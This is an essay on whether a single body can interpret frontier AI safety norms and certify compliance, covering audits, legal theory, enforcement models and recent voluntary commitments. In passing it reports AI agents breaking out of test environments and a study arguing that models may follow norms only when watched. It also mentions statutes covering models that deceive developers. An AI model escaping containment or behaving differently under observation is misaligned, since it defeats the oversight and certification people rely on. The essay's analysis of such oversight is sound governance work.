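# Whether a single authority can certify AI systems' compliance with agreed safety norms

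## What it means to interpret a safety norm and to certify compliance

Companies that build the most capable AI models, and a growing number of governments, accept broadly similar safety rules, under which developers should test models for dangerous abilities, add protection in proportion to what the tests find, and report serious accidents. These rules are safety norms, meaning shared standards about acceptable risk or required safeguards, whether or not a legislature has enacted them. Companies and governments agree much less about who decides what a norm requires in a particular case and who may certify compliance. To certify compliance is to state formally that a model or company meets the norm, in a way that others can rely on. A single body could do both jobs for everyone, or each party could continue to interpret the norms for itself.

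In the summer of 2026 the US government twice stepped in to restrict or delay access to new models, and by July the heads of three leading developers had all called in writing for outside testing before release, as Axios' *Behind the Curtain* recounted. They disagreed about who should have the final say. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wants a federal agency with the power to block a release, modeled on the one that oversees aviation. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind wants a standards body that AI companies fund and the federal government oversees, like the one that polices Wall Street brokers. Sam Altman of OpenAI wants a US-led international forum that certifies countries as well as companies. In the Los Angeles Times' *DeepMind chief urges Washington to back global AI watchdog* (2026), Hassabis objected that developers and officials were settling each release ad hoc, which he thought could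 not last. By September the three companies were discussing a joint body to test models before deployment, according to a CNN report cited in Rubio-Licht's *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (2026).

### Models, developers and frameworks

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, and a developer is the organisation that trains it. Researchers tend to define frontier models by capability. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, count a system as frontier if its performance is at most a year behind the state of the art. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) also uses capability, with no fixed threshold for size or computing power.

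Legislators prefer to define which models a law covers by the amount of computation used to train them. California's SB 53, whose definitions are reproduced by the legal research site CounselStack, covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model presents "systemic risk" above 10²⁵, as *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) notes. A model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations therefore falls under the European presumption but outside the Californian law, whatever it can do. Applying such a threshold takes no judgment, but computing power is only a proxy for danger. In *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, Maldonado explains that a definition drawn too broadly places needless duties on harmless models, while one drawn too narrowly leaves out risky ones.

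Developers write most of the detailed norms. A safety framework is a document in which a developer states which risks it tests for, what level of capability or risk requires further safeguards (the threshold), and what those safeguards are. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) lists the usual contents as methods for finding and assessing risks, thresholds, mitigations, commitments to pause, and arrangements for internal governance. At least 12 companies had published or announced a framework by November 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), and many of the measures in them were voluntary. Importantly for certification, the frameworks typically contain no explicit numerical limit on risk, unlike risk management in aviation or nuclear power, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

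### Four functions that one authority might combine

A "single authority" for AI safety could mean a body that writes the norm, interprets it, checks the facts, or imposes consequences for noncompliance. One institution can perform all four functions, or they can be split among several, and most disputes about who should be in charge concern only one or two of them.

Engineers and trade officials have long broken certification into steps. *ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018), a primer from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes them in order. First, someone specifies a requirement. Tests, inspections or audits then produce evidence, and someone uses it to decide whether the object fulfils the requirement. Someone issues an attestation, the formal statement of fulfilment, only after that decision. Later surveillance checks that the statement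 still holds.

Gaia-X's *Attestation* reproduces the international standard definition, which includes a note that the assurance an attestation provides is not by itself a contractual or legal guarantee. A failed assessment has consequences only if a statute, a contract or a wary customer imposes them.

This scheme has no separate step for interpretation, and ordinary products hardly need one. Carnahan and Phelps use the example of a water pipe. The standard specifies the pressure the pipe must withstand and the test method, so once the laboratory has its reading, deciding compliance means comparing two numbers. They ask that standards be precise and open to objective verification, but norms about the risks of frontier models mostly don't meet that condition. Whoever decides whether the evidence is good enough, including someone employed as a tester, must therefore interpret the norm as part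 of that decision.

Recent proposals divide the functions differently. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei proposes that a public agency or authorised private organisations test models and that the government decide whether to block them. OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint for a federal law would require an evaluation by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's model-testing office. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, Khan (2026) found that the evaluator under this blueprint could not stop a release, and that the developer could release the model if the evaluator missed its deadline. In *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) found that almost every evaluation body in twenty jurisdictions that host no frontier developer, including the EU, also lacked the power to act on its own findings.

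### One norm and two honest readers

A hypothetical norm requires models with high cyber capability to have adequate safeguards before release. A developer tests a new model, and an outside laboratory repeats every test and gets the same results. The model completes 14 of 20 hacking exercises that most professional security testers fail. A filter blocks 98% of harmful requests, and two specialists need 30 hours to find wording that gets past it. Forty partner companies already have the model, and the public launch is a month away.

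One reader concludes that the developer has complied. This reader takes "high" capability to mean carrying out an attack from start to finish, which 14 separate exercises do not establish. Even if they did, anyone able to spend 30 hours of expert labour on the filter could probably mount the attack without the model. The reader also argues that lending a model to vetted partners does not count as releasing it.

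Another reader finds a breach, reasoning that a model that outperforms most professionals has high capability in any useful sense. On this reading, the 30 hours needed to find a bypass protect the public only until somebody posts a working prompt online, after which the bypass takes a minute. This reader also considers the model already released, because forty outside companies are using it.

Both readers have their facts right and are acting in good faith. Further testing might narrow their dispute over "high" a little, but it would not help settle what "release" or "adequate" means. "Release" needs a definition, and the dispute over "adequate" is a disagreement about how much risk the public should bear.

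Real documents are worded just as loosely. Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025) collected examples in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*. Anthropic wrote that it "may" seek outside expert input before final decisions, Google DeepMind expected its concrete security measures to "evolve substantially", and OpenAI's first framework described its own risk thresholds as speculative. Khan found that OpenAI's federal blueprint never defines "severe risk", although its provisions on evaluation, whistleblowers and liability all depend on the term.

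A reporting deadline is a different kind of norm because two honest readers will agree on whether a report was late. SB 53, as reproduced by CounselStack, requires a developer to report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models allows 2 to 15 days depending on severity, according to the Future of Life Institute (2025). *Congress moves at tech pace* reports that the FRONTIER Act, a 2026 US House bill, would allow 72 hours.

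They may still disagree on whether there was anything to report. Suppose thieves copy a model's weights, the numerical parameters of the trained model, and nobody comes to harm. In California the theft is not a critical safety incident, because unauthorised access counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. Under the FRONTIER Act the theft alone would count, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). The drafters settled this question of interpretation in advance, though in opposite ways. Both texts also cover a model that deceives its developer in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk", a phrase that needs interpreting as much as "adequate" does. Settling such definitions can take years. Khan notes that four years after Congress passed a 2022 law on reporting cyber incidents, there was still no agreement on which incidents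 it covers.

In *From Principles to Rules*, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) explain why lawmakers might not want to write every norm as precisely as a deadline. Specific rules give developers certainty and are cheaper to enforce, but they become outdated quickly and encourage box-ticking. General principles cost more to enforce, but they suit a regulator who does not yet know which conduct would best serve its aim. The paper recommends starting mostly with principles, under close oversight, and moving towards rules over time. This advice rests partly on the assumption that regulators are better at judging a company's practices than at writing detailed requirements, and the paper concedes that readers who reject its assumptions might favour more rules from the start.

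Two years later, the case for rules is somewhat stronger. In 2023 and 2024, Amodei thought the risks were too indistinct for targeted legislation, but he now considers them definite enough for mandatory testing in four areas. The measurements that a precise rule would need are still lagging, however, so for now someone has to interpret the norms. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) says evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want are notoriously hard to build, and it finds little agreement on the key risks.

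### Compliance audits and adequacy assessments

A compliance audit is an outside check of whether a developer followed its own framework. An adequacy assessment is an outside judgment of whether the framework and the safeguards are good enough to keep risk acceptable. Homewood and colleagues make the same distinction, though they prefer the word "review" for checks that a company undergoes voluntarily. If a framework promises one day of testing and the developer does it, the developer passes its compliance audit, but an adequacy assessor might conclude from the same record that one day is worthless. A developer can also break an unusually strict promise and still have a model that is safe enough.

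"Audit" can mean more than one of these. Brundage and colleagues, for instance, use "frontier AI auditing" to mean both verifying a company's claims and evaluating its systems and practices against outside standards and its own policies.

A compliance audit usually involves some interpretation as well as fact-checking. Homewood and colleagues describe three ways to conduct one. The reviewer can apply the developer's framework as it stands, translate it into a list of controls and check each of them, or translate it into processes and grade how mature each one is. Whoever translates the framework decides what the developer's promises meant. If the wording is too vague to translate, the reviewer may have to report that compliance cannot be determined.

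An adequacy assessment requires much more than a compliance audit, because the assessor needs a view of acceptable risk that isn't simply taken from the company under assessment. The FRONTIER Act includes both. Large developers would undergo a yearly compliance audit. The very largest would also retain an independent verification organization, a government-licensed private body, to judge whether their safeguards achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines this as mitigation adequate to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Two competent assessors could agree on every probability and still disagree about whether the benefits outweigh the risk, since one may value faster medical research more than the other does.

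Current practice falls well short of these designs. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, found that even outside assessments of compliance were limited and that no standardised external audits existed.

### What a certificate can be about

In standards terminology, certification is attestation by a third party, someone other than the supplier or the buyer. A company's attestation about its own product is called a declaration. For frontier AI, people have proposed certifying models, companies, verifiers and countries, but a certificate for one of these supports only weak conclusions about the others.

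Certifying an AI model is most like certifying a water pipe, except that developers keep changing the model and the software around it. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate finding can therefore become misleading within days or weeks, and they want conclusions to lapse automatically when the assumptions behind them fail. They also think it is a mistake to examine only the model, since a model that no customer ever uses can cause harm if it is stolen or used inside the company. A company-level certificate would cover security, internal use and how managers make safety decisions, but it would not guarantee that later versions of the model comply.

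Certifying a verifier is called accreditation, which the Standards Portal defines as a third party's formal demonstration that an assessment body is competent for specific tasks. The FRONTIER Act's licences for verification organizations are a form of accreditation. The "auditor of auditors" that Brundage and colleagues propose, modelled on the US board that oversees accounting firms, would also accredit verifiers. Competent verifiers can still disagree about what a norm requires, so both readers of the invented cyber norm could hold the same licence.

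Altman's forum would certify countries, which is an even less direct check on any particular model. The forum would presumably certify that a national oversight system meets a shared standard, and people relying on the certification would be trusting that system's own auditors and officials.

Certification can also fail regardless of what is being certified. *AI Certification* (Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and colleagues, 2021) describes two common failures drawn from the management literature: the certified organisation displays the symbol without changing its practice, or the programme does not achieve its stated goals. A good compliance audit guards against the first, but only something like an adequacy assessment would detect that an organisation is faithfully following a useless standard.

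### Three senses of "bind"

Under self-interpretation, which international lawyers call auto-interpretation, each party decides for itself what a norm it has accepted requires. The alternative is a common interpreter, a person or body whose reading all parties treat as final. Whether norms can bind developers without a common interpreter depends heavily on what "bind" means. Writers on the subject often shift between using it to mean that developers feel obliged to comply, that they would be worse off if they didn't, and that they are forced to.

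A norm binds by felt obligation when a developer's leaders and staff believe they ought to comply. That belief can affect what they do, but companies' past behavior gives little reason to rely on it. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* cites a study that found AI companies kept their voluntary commitments inconsistently, doing best on measures such as watermarking and worst on securing model weights.

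A norm can bind a developer if breaking it means losing something the developer values. The loss may be a fine, such as the FRONTIER Act's penalty of up to $1 million per violation per day. It may also be a government contract, an insurance policy or a large customer. These other losses matter because so few norms have the force of law. In the jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues mapped, only 22 percent of the relevant provisions were legally binding.

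Forcing a developer to comply is a further step. A rich developer can pay a fine and carry on, but the same bill would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model's development, deployment or internal use after a written finding of imminent catastrophic risk.

Interpretation affects felt obligation, loss and compulsion differently. A developer that interprets its own norms can feel bound by them and never find itself in breach. For a breach to lead to a loss, someone else's interpretation has to count, though insurers, customers and courts need not share the same one. Compulsion requires one official's interpretation to prevail, at least until a judge reviews it. The test for the cases that follow is whether a developer that breaks a norm, as interpreted by someone else, loses something it would rather keep. Compulsion counts separately, where anyone holds that power, and felt obligation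 alone does not pass.

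## Arguments for and against needing a common interpreter

Thomas Hobbes argued for a common interpreter in *Of Reason, and Science*, a chapter of *Leviathan* (1651), using the example of a disputed sum. Even skilled accountants make mistakes, he wrote, and a total does not become correct because many people approve it. So when two parties disagree about an account, they must agree to accept an arbitrator's reasoning, or they will come to blows or leave the matter undecided. Hobbes scorned people who call for "right reason" to be the judge when they mean their own, comparing them to card players who, after trumps have been turned, treat whichever suit they hold most of as trumps.

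John Locke was more worried about bias. His *Of Property and Government*, a selection from his political writing of 1689, lists three things people lack without a government: a settled law, a known and impartial judge, and the power to carry out a sentence. He argues that passion makes people go too far when they judge their own cases, and that they are careless about other people's. A developer assessing itself would probably be lenient, a rival would be harsh, and a customer unaffected by an incident might not bother to look.

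Hobbes's problem of disagreement is harder to fix than Locke's problem of bias. Several impartial auditors, each applying the norm separately, would remove most of the bias but could still disagree, as the two honest readers of the invented cyber norm did.

Hobbes and Locke also differed over how much power the interpreter should have. In *Of Civil Laws*, a later chapter of *Leviathan*, Hobbes wrote that only the sovereign may appoint interpreters, because a crafty interpreter could otherwise twist the law and in effect become the legislator. Locke listed the judge and the power to punish separately, and he feared unlimited power more than disorder. He thought a person was much worse off exposed to the arbitrary will of one man commanding 100,000 than to 100,000 men acting singly.

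To explain what a legal system adds to a set of customs, the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart imagined a community with only primary rules, which tell people what they must or must not do. In *Law as the Union of Primary and Secondary Rules*, the fifth chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961), he described a community with no procedure for resolving doubts about a rule, changing one, or establishing that somebody broke one. Secondary rules supply these procedures. They include rules of adjudication, which empower someone to determine "conclusively" whether a violation occurred (quoted in *The Meaning of Law in The Concept of Law*). Without such rules, Hart argued, disputes over violations can go on indefinitely. He thought this a much more serious defect than the lack of official punishment, and observed that many societies remedied it long before they introduced such punishment.

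Someone with the final say can still be wrong. Hart compared judges to the official scorer in a game, whose ruling stands even if the scorer has misapplied the scoring rule. If the rule were that the score is whatever the scorer says, people would be playing a different game, which he called "scorer's discretion". *Hart on Judicial Discretion* explains that he accepted that judges have some discretion but denied that it goes this far. A certifier could likewise have the final say on whether a safeguard is adequate without being free to call anything adequate.

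States have often had to manage without rules of adjudication, because many treaties have no judge. The international lawyer Leo Gross argued in *States as Organs of International Law and the Problem of Autointerpretation* (1953) that a state's own reading of the law is not a decision and does not bind anyone else. If two states each declare themselves in the right, neither declaration outranks the other. Similarly, when a developer declares its own safeguards adequate, its interpretation has no more authority than its critics' interpretations. The developer's interpretation usually prevails in practice, however, because the developer decides whether to release the model.

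### The Hadfield and Weingast model

None of this explains why anyone would act on an interpreter's ruling if no government enforced it. In *What is Law?* (2011), the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and the political scientist Barry Weingast use a model to examine whether people can deter wrongdoing without police or an agreement to act together. In their model, people can do so if an institution tells everyone which acts are wrongful.

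The model has one seller and two buyers, who trade repeatedly. Each buyer pays a price P in advance for a good worth V, and the seller spends c to deliver it properly. Sometimes the seller can save c by cutting a corner. Whether this breaks the contract depends on the buyer's own circumstances and reasoning, which outsiders cannot reproduce. For instance, a delivery a few days late is fine for most manufacturers but may be useless to one that keeps no stock. Hadfield and Weingast call this private way of judging an idiosyncratic logic. They don't assume that either side is dishonest.

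A wronged buyer's only weapon is to stop buying for one period. The seller earns P − c on each honest sale and values next period's profit at a fraction δ of today's. The model assumes that

δ(P − c) < c < 2δ(P − c).

The seller saves more by cheating than it loses if one buyer walks away, but less than it loses if both do, so a boycott deters cheating only if both buyers join.

Boycotting also hurts the buyers, since both would rather keep buying from a seller who sometimes cheats than go without. Neither cares what happens to the other, yet the buyer who was not cheated would have to give up a worthwhile purchase to punish a wrong done to the other.

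A promise by each buyer to boycott whenever either of them feels cheated fails because neither can tell what the other will count as cheating. Announcing "I was cheated" does not help, because the seller cannot predict the announcements and so cannot avoid provoking them.

Hadfield and Weingast then add an institution that publicly classifies acts as wrongful or not wrongful, supplying what they call a common logic. It has no power to punish, but everyone can use its past decisions and stated principles to predict how it would classify a new case. The buyers now boycott when the institution classifies the seller's act as wrongful, whatever their private opinions, and the seller knows which acts to avoid.

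With a common classification, the buyers know when to boycott, but they still need a reason to give up a purchase, since a boycott cannot recover money already lost. They boycott to show that they still find the institution's rulings worth supporting, which others cannot observe directly. If a buyer fails to boycott when a ruling calls for it, the other buyer and the seller conclude that it has given up on the system. The threat of a boycott then collapses, and the seller resumes cheating. A buyer therefore weighs one lost purchase against the protection it would lose in every later period.

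That trade is worthwhile only if the institution agrees with the buyer's own judgment often enough. A patient buyer may need little agreement, so a common interpreter can matter more to them than an accurate one. For example, a good might be worth 100 and cost 60, with a seller who cheats one time in five when nobody deters it (the figures are illustrative, not the authors'). Skipping a purchase gives up an expected 20. If each future period counts for 90 percent of the one before, an end to all cheating would be worth 180. A buyer who is confident that the other will join should therefore boycott even if the institution condemns only one in nine of the acts the buyer considers wrongful. A buyer who counts each period at half the one before would need the institution to condemn all of them.

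Hadfield and Weingast show that a clear, common classification is enough to sustain punishment by separate parties in the setting they describe, but they do not prove that such punishment always needs one. They conjecture that it can survive only limited ambiguity, because if buyers might understand a ruling differently, they cannot tell whether a buyer who fails to join a boycott has given up on the system or merely read the case another way. The model also has only two buyers, both of whom are essential, and assumes that everyone can see what the seller did.

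### A worked example

The same reasoning applies to a hypothetical AI developer that gains 11, in arbitrary units, by leaving out a safeguard that a norm requires. It has two large customers, and each can impose a loss of 6 by taking its business elsewhere. The developer is still 5 ahead if one customer leaves but 1 behind if both do, so it takes both to make the omission unprofitable.

Each customer loses 3 by boycotting. If all the customers join, each gains 5, because the developer stops committing such breaches. Otherwise they gain nothing. If p is the chance that everyone else joins, a customer expects a net gain from boycotting when 5p is greater than 3, so p must exceed 0.6.

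With no common interpreter, each customer has to guess how the others read the norm. Suppose each of the others independently has a 0.9 chance of reading it the same way, and acts on that reading. With two customers, p is 0.9 and enforcement works. Suppose instead that there are six smaller customers, each able to impose a loss of 2. Five boycotts would impose a loss of only 10, so all six are necessary. The chance that the other five all agree is 0.9^5, or about 0.59. This is just under the 0.6 threshold, so nobody boycotts and the developer keeps its 11.

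| Customers (all needed) | Chance that each other customer agrees | Chance that all the others join | Expected net benefit of boycotting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | −0.50 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.90 | +1.50 |
| 6 | 0.90 | 0.59 | −0.05 |
| 6 | 0.95 | 0.77 | +0.87 |
| 6, all following one ruling | 1.00 | 1.00 | +2.00 |

Even if all six customers privately believe that the developer broke the norm, enforcement fails because none of them can count on the other five to join. A public ruling fixes this without changing anyone's mind about AI safety, but only if customers follow it. If each customer ignored the interpreter one time in ten, the chance that the other five all joined would be back at 0.59.

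The example depends heavily on requiring all six customers to act. A single customer able to impose a loss of 12 could act on its own interpretation, regardless of what the others thought. Requiring fewer than all six would also help. If each could impose a loss of 3, any four would be enough, and the chance that at least three of the other five agree is 0.99.

But when not everyone has to join the boycott, customers are tempted to leave it to others. If everyone benefits once four have joined, a customer's own decision matters only when exactly three others join, which happens about 7 percent of the time. Joining therefore gains the customer about 0.36 on average but loses them 3. Hadfield and Weingast acknowledge that free riding could destroy enforcement in larger groups. They expect some enforcement to survive in groups small enough that one absence would shake people's confidence in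 the system, but they have not shown this.

### Compliance without a common interpreter

The main opposing theories come from international law. *The New Sovereignty* (1995), by Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes, argues that states mostly intend to keep their treaties, and that failures usually result from ambiguous wording, a lack of money or expertise, or the time it takes to change course. Because punishment addresses none of these causes, the book recommends managing compliance through reporting, technical help and continual discussion in which a state must justify its conduct to the others. A state that cannot do so risks its standing in the organisations it depends on.

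This theory works well if the developer left out the safeguard because it misread the norm. If it would gain only 1 by persisting, a conversation could be enough to make it comply, and one customer's threat to leave certainly would be. Discussion can also help when the developer has 11 at stake. If it raises agreement among the six customers from 0.9 to 0.95, the chance that the other five all join rises to 0.77 and enforcement recovers. However, the developer will also offer reasons, and it can afford good lawyers. If its justification sounds plausible enough to lower agreement to 0.85, the chance falls to 0.44.

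George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom made the best-known reply to the managerial theory in a 1996 article. They argued that states comply so readily because many treaties require little more than states would have done anyway, and that more demanding agreements need enforcement because states gain more by breaking them. The same may be true of safety norms. A developer's record of publishing reports on time is weak evidence of whether it would postpone a profitable release if a norm required it to. The managerial theory also still includes interpretation. Chayes and Chayes objected mainly to punishment, and they counted informal rulings by a treaty's own bodies among the tools of management.

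Andrew Guzman's *How International Law Works* (2008) challenges the need for a common interpreter more directly. Guzman explains compliance through reputation, reciprocity and retaliation, all of which can operate without a court. When a state breaks its word, other states trust it less and offer it worse terms. Each decides for itself and acts out of self-interest, because it expects to be let down next.

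Customers may not lose anything by punishing a developer. Hadfield and Weingast discuss the economist Avner Greif's account of the eleventh-century Maghribi traders, in which a merchant was better off refusing to hire an agent known to have cheated someone else, because the agent would have cheated him too. If AI customers are in the same position, they don't need to know what the others will do. Suppose that each of six customers separately concludes, with probability 0.9, that the developer broke the norm, and leaves for its own protection. If the developer loses 2 for each customer that leaves, its expected loss is 10.8. That would prevent a breach worth 10 to the developer but not one worth 11, and it doesn't require all six customers to agree in the same case.

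The argument is weaker when a breach endangers people other than the customers. A bank using a model to summarise documents may lose nothing if the same model helps a stranger attack a hospital, so the bank would be making a sacrifice by leaving. Guzman also recognised that a breach harms a reputation less when the obligation was unclear, because observers cannot tell bad faith from an honest difference of interpretation.

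Reciprocity, in which one party stops complying because another has stopped, is a poor way to enforce safety norms. If a developer answers a rival's breach by dropping its own safeguards, the public suffers much of the harm. Misreadings can also start a cycle of retaliation. If each party mistakes one innocent act in ten for a breach and retaliates, the chance that nobody has retaliated by mistake after ten innocent acts is about 35 percent.

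Another approach is to write norms precisely enough to leave little to interpret. In the example, precision raises the chance that any two customers agree. If that chance is 0.95, enforcement works with up to ten customers when all of them are necessary. At 0.99, which might be realistic for a reporting deadline, it works with up to 51. For norms of that kind, precision is a reasonable substitute for an interpreter.

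Hobbes doubted that drafting could make laws much clearer. In *Of Civil Laws* he wrote that people misread short laws because a word or two has several meanings, and long laws because many words do. The long statutory definitions of a critical safety incident support his point, since they still contain phrases that need interpreting. If two honest readers agree only half the time about whether a safeguard is "adequate", even the two-customer version of the example fails.

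People can also converge on a reading that no official has chosen. The economist Thomas Schelling observed that two people who must meet in New York without communicating will often both go to Grand Central Station, an obvious choice, or focal point, that each expects the other to think of. A focal reading makes people's judgments correlated, whereas the 0.59 figure applies only if they are independent. If there is a 0.9 chance that all the customers find the same reading obvious, the chance that the others all join is 0.9, however many customers there are.

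Hadfield and Weingast accept that a community whose members already classify conduct alike needs no outside institution. Developers, insurers, governments and customers may not be such a community. Focal readings develop through repeated, similar cases, and each generation of models brings cases without precedent. In the invented cyber norm, for instance, a customer would have no settled practice to consult on whether lending a model to forty partners counts as releasing it. Hart similarly thought customary rules could suffice for a small, close-knit community in stable surroundings. Such rules also change slowly, and nobody can deliberately revise them when the risks change.

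Some critics reject the idea of a final interpreter. Pehar's (2014) *Ambiguity, Leviathan, and the Question of Ultimate Interpreter* treats Hobbes's theory as a response to political ambiguity and sets out a way to undermine the idea that an appointed or elected body could be the final interpreter. A common worry is that a ruling also consists of words, so someone must interpret the ruling, and so on without end. Under the model, this regress may stop in practice, because a customer deciding whether to boycott needs to know only whether this act was a breach, and an interpreter can answer yes or no. The reasons behind the answer may still be ambiguous when the next case comes.

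### What kind of body the interpreter could be

An interpreter can coordinate customers only if they all follow the same one. If two respected interpreters gave opposite rulings and each of the six customers picked one to follow at random, the chance that all six would pick the same one is about 3 percent. Hadfield and Weingast therefore describe an authoritative steward, a single arbiter able to resolve gaps and ambiguities. Several private verifiers could still compete to do the inspections, as proposals for regulatory markets envisage, if one body settled what their shared standard means.

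Institutions other than governments can also serve as the interpreter. Hadfield and Weingast's examples of institutions that supply a common logic include the US Supreme Court, village elders, a Dutch merchants' guild and the Archbishop of Hamburg. They expect a successful interpreter to make decisions that are stable and general enough for people to predict the next one, to have no stake in the result, and to hear evidence and arguments from those affected. An interpreter whose income depends on the developer it is judging would struggle to meet the second requirement.

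These qualities protect only the people whose cooperation the system needs. Hadfield and Weingast consider adding a peasant as a third buyer to a model with two elite buyers. If the elite buyers can deter the seller by themselves, the common logic can exclude wrongs against the peasant and still work. An AI certifier that relied on large corporate customers to act on its rulings might similarly neglect risks to people who buy nothing from the developer. That is a reason to involve governments or insurers, or to give the public a formal say in how the interpreter reads the norm.

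The interpreter in the model cannot punish anyone, which may be an advantage. It depends on others to enforce its rulings, so it has to keep them predictable and fair enough that others continue to do so. Hadfield and Weingast suspect that a body with its own power to coerce is free of this constraint and can enforce something closer to arbitrary commands, as Locke also feared. But a ruling that relies on boycotts is useless against a developer whose customers have no good alternative. Someone then needs the power to compel compliance, though it need not be the body that interprets the norm.

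The interpreter also need not be the only body that checks the facts. In the model, everyone can see what the seller did, but outsiders usually cannot see what happens inside an AI company. Several laboratories could test the same AI system and send their results to one interpreter. If the results conflicted, the interpreter would have to decide which to accept, because a dispute about the facts can prevent a boycott as easily as a dispute about wording.

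Testing may also be unable to establish some facts. Baum, Binkytė and Jahn (2026), in *Norms at a Price*, argue that behavioural evidence from training cannot distinguish a model that always follows a norm from one that follows it only when it expects someone to be watching. If they are right, a certificate based on that evidence could cover only how the model behaved under observation, no matter who issued it.

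## Voluntary commitments and the reviewers companies invite

The first shared safety norms for frontier AI were promises that developers made to governments, with no statute to back them. In July 2023 seven US companies agreed to eight commitments at the White House, including commitments to have outsiders test models before release and to protect model weights from theft. Nine more companies joined over the following year. In May 2024 the British and South Korean governments secured a second set of promises, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, at a summit in Seoul.

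### The Seoul commitments and how companies scored

Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI among them, along with Mistral AI in Europe, G42 in the Middle East, and Naver, Samsung and Zhipu.ai in Asia. The list in the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) had grown by February 2025, and Longterm Wiki, an online reference work, puts the total at 20.

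Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in February 2025. The framework had to set thresholds beyond which a model's severe risks would be "intolerable" unless adequately mitigated. Longterm Wiki summarises the central term as a commitment not to develop or deploy a model that exceeded those thresholds. This is demanding on paper because it covers development as well as release.

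Each company that signed decided what its own commitments required. Signatories set their own thresholds, with input from their home governments "as appropriate", and judged for themselves whether their safeguards were adequate. They also agreed to explain how, "if at all", outsiders helped to assess whether they kept to their frameworks, so a company could comply by saying that no outsiders were involved.

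An earlier summit had already given some reason to doubt that companies would read such promises strictly. At Bletchley Park in 2023, four developers agreed to open their systems to government testers before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* cites a Politico report from April 2024 that three of the four had yet to do so. The magazine asked the responsible British department when it would push for mandatory commitments, and the department replied that the Seoul agreements spoke for themselves.

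In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the eight White House commitments into a detailed rubric and graded all 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and the average was a little over 50 percent. On securing model weights, the average was 17 percent, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

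A company that guards its weights well but publishes nothing about it scores zero under this method, so the low marks for security partly measure secrecy. The researchers also had to decide what counted as keeping each vague promise, so a company that disliked its score could fairly say it had never agreed to the rubric.

In late 2025, the French nonprofit SaferAI graded twelve frameworks that companies had published under the Seoul commitments, using 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries. Scores ranged from 8 to 35 percent. The scores measured the frameworks' adequacy rather than the companies' compliance, and even the company that scored 8 percent had kept its Seoul promise to publish a framework.

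### The White House accord of September 2026

President Trump and six technology executives signed a newer set of promises on 29 September 2026, after a summer in which AI agents repeatedly broke out of test environments. The executives were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs* calls the text a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", and Trump published it as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* describes it as a "statement of principles" in which the companies voluntarily commit to "robust internal controls".

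Under the accord each company sets up four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor models during training and deployment for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and keep them from breaking into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator, engaged by the company, checks whether the controls and monitoring operate as intended.
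4. An independent committee of the company's board oversees the process and receives reports from the internal team and the outside auditor.

The third layer uses an outside auditor, but only for a fairly weak kind of compliance audit. The auditor has to find out whether the controls operate as the company intended, so controls that run exactly as designed but catch very little would pass. Because each company engages its own auditor, "robust" could also end up meaning something different for each signatory. The signatories did agree to meet regularly to develop common standards, which may narrow the differences. However, none of the four layers includes anyone who could settle a disagreement between two companies or between two auditors.

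Financial Express' *Trump renames AI to ‘Super Intelligence’* reported that Trump called the accord "morally binding" while acknowledging that it is not legally enforceable. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up part of the deal as "police yourselves". Trump himself praised the companies for their "tremendous self-policing" in remarks carried by Israel National News' *Tech giants sign AI safety agreement backed by Trump*. The only body in the design that could penalize anyone for a breach is the board committee, whose members owe their duties mainly to the company and its shareholders.

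The accord is in some ways more concrete than the Seoul commitments, since it requires an outside auditor, while the Seoul commitments only asked companies to say whether they used outsiders. But it is less demanding in another way, because none of its four layers includes a point at which a company must stop, while Seoul signatories promised to withhold a model that crossed their own thresholds.

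### Frameworks that their authors can rewrite

A developer that has only consented to a norm can usually withdraw or revise its consent. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the first safety framework, sorts models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with stricter safeguards at each higher level. In the original September 2023 version, Anthropic said it would "commit to define ASL-4 by the time we reach ASL-3". In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 protections. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* pointed out that the policy then in force did not publicly define ASL-4.

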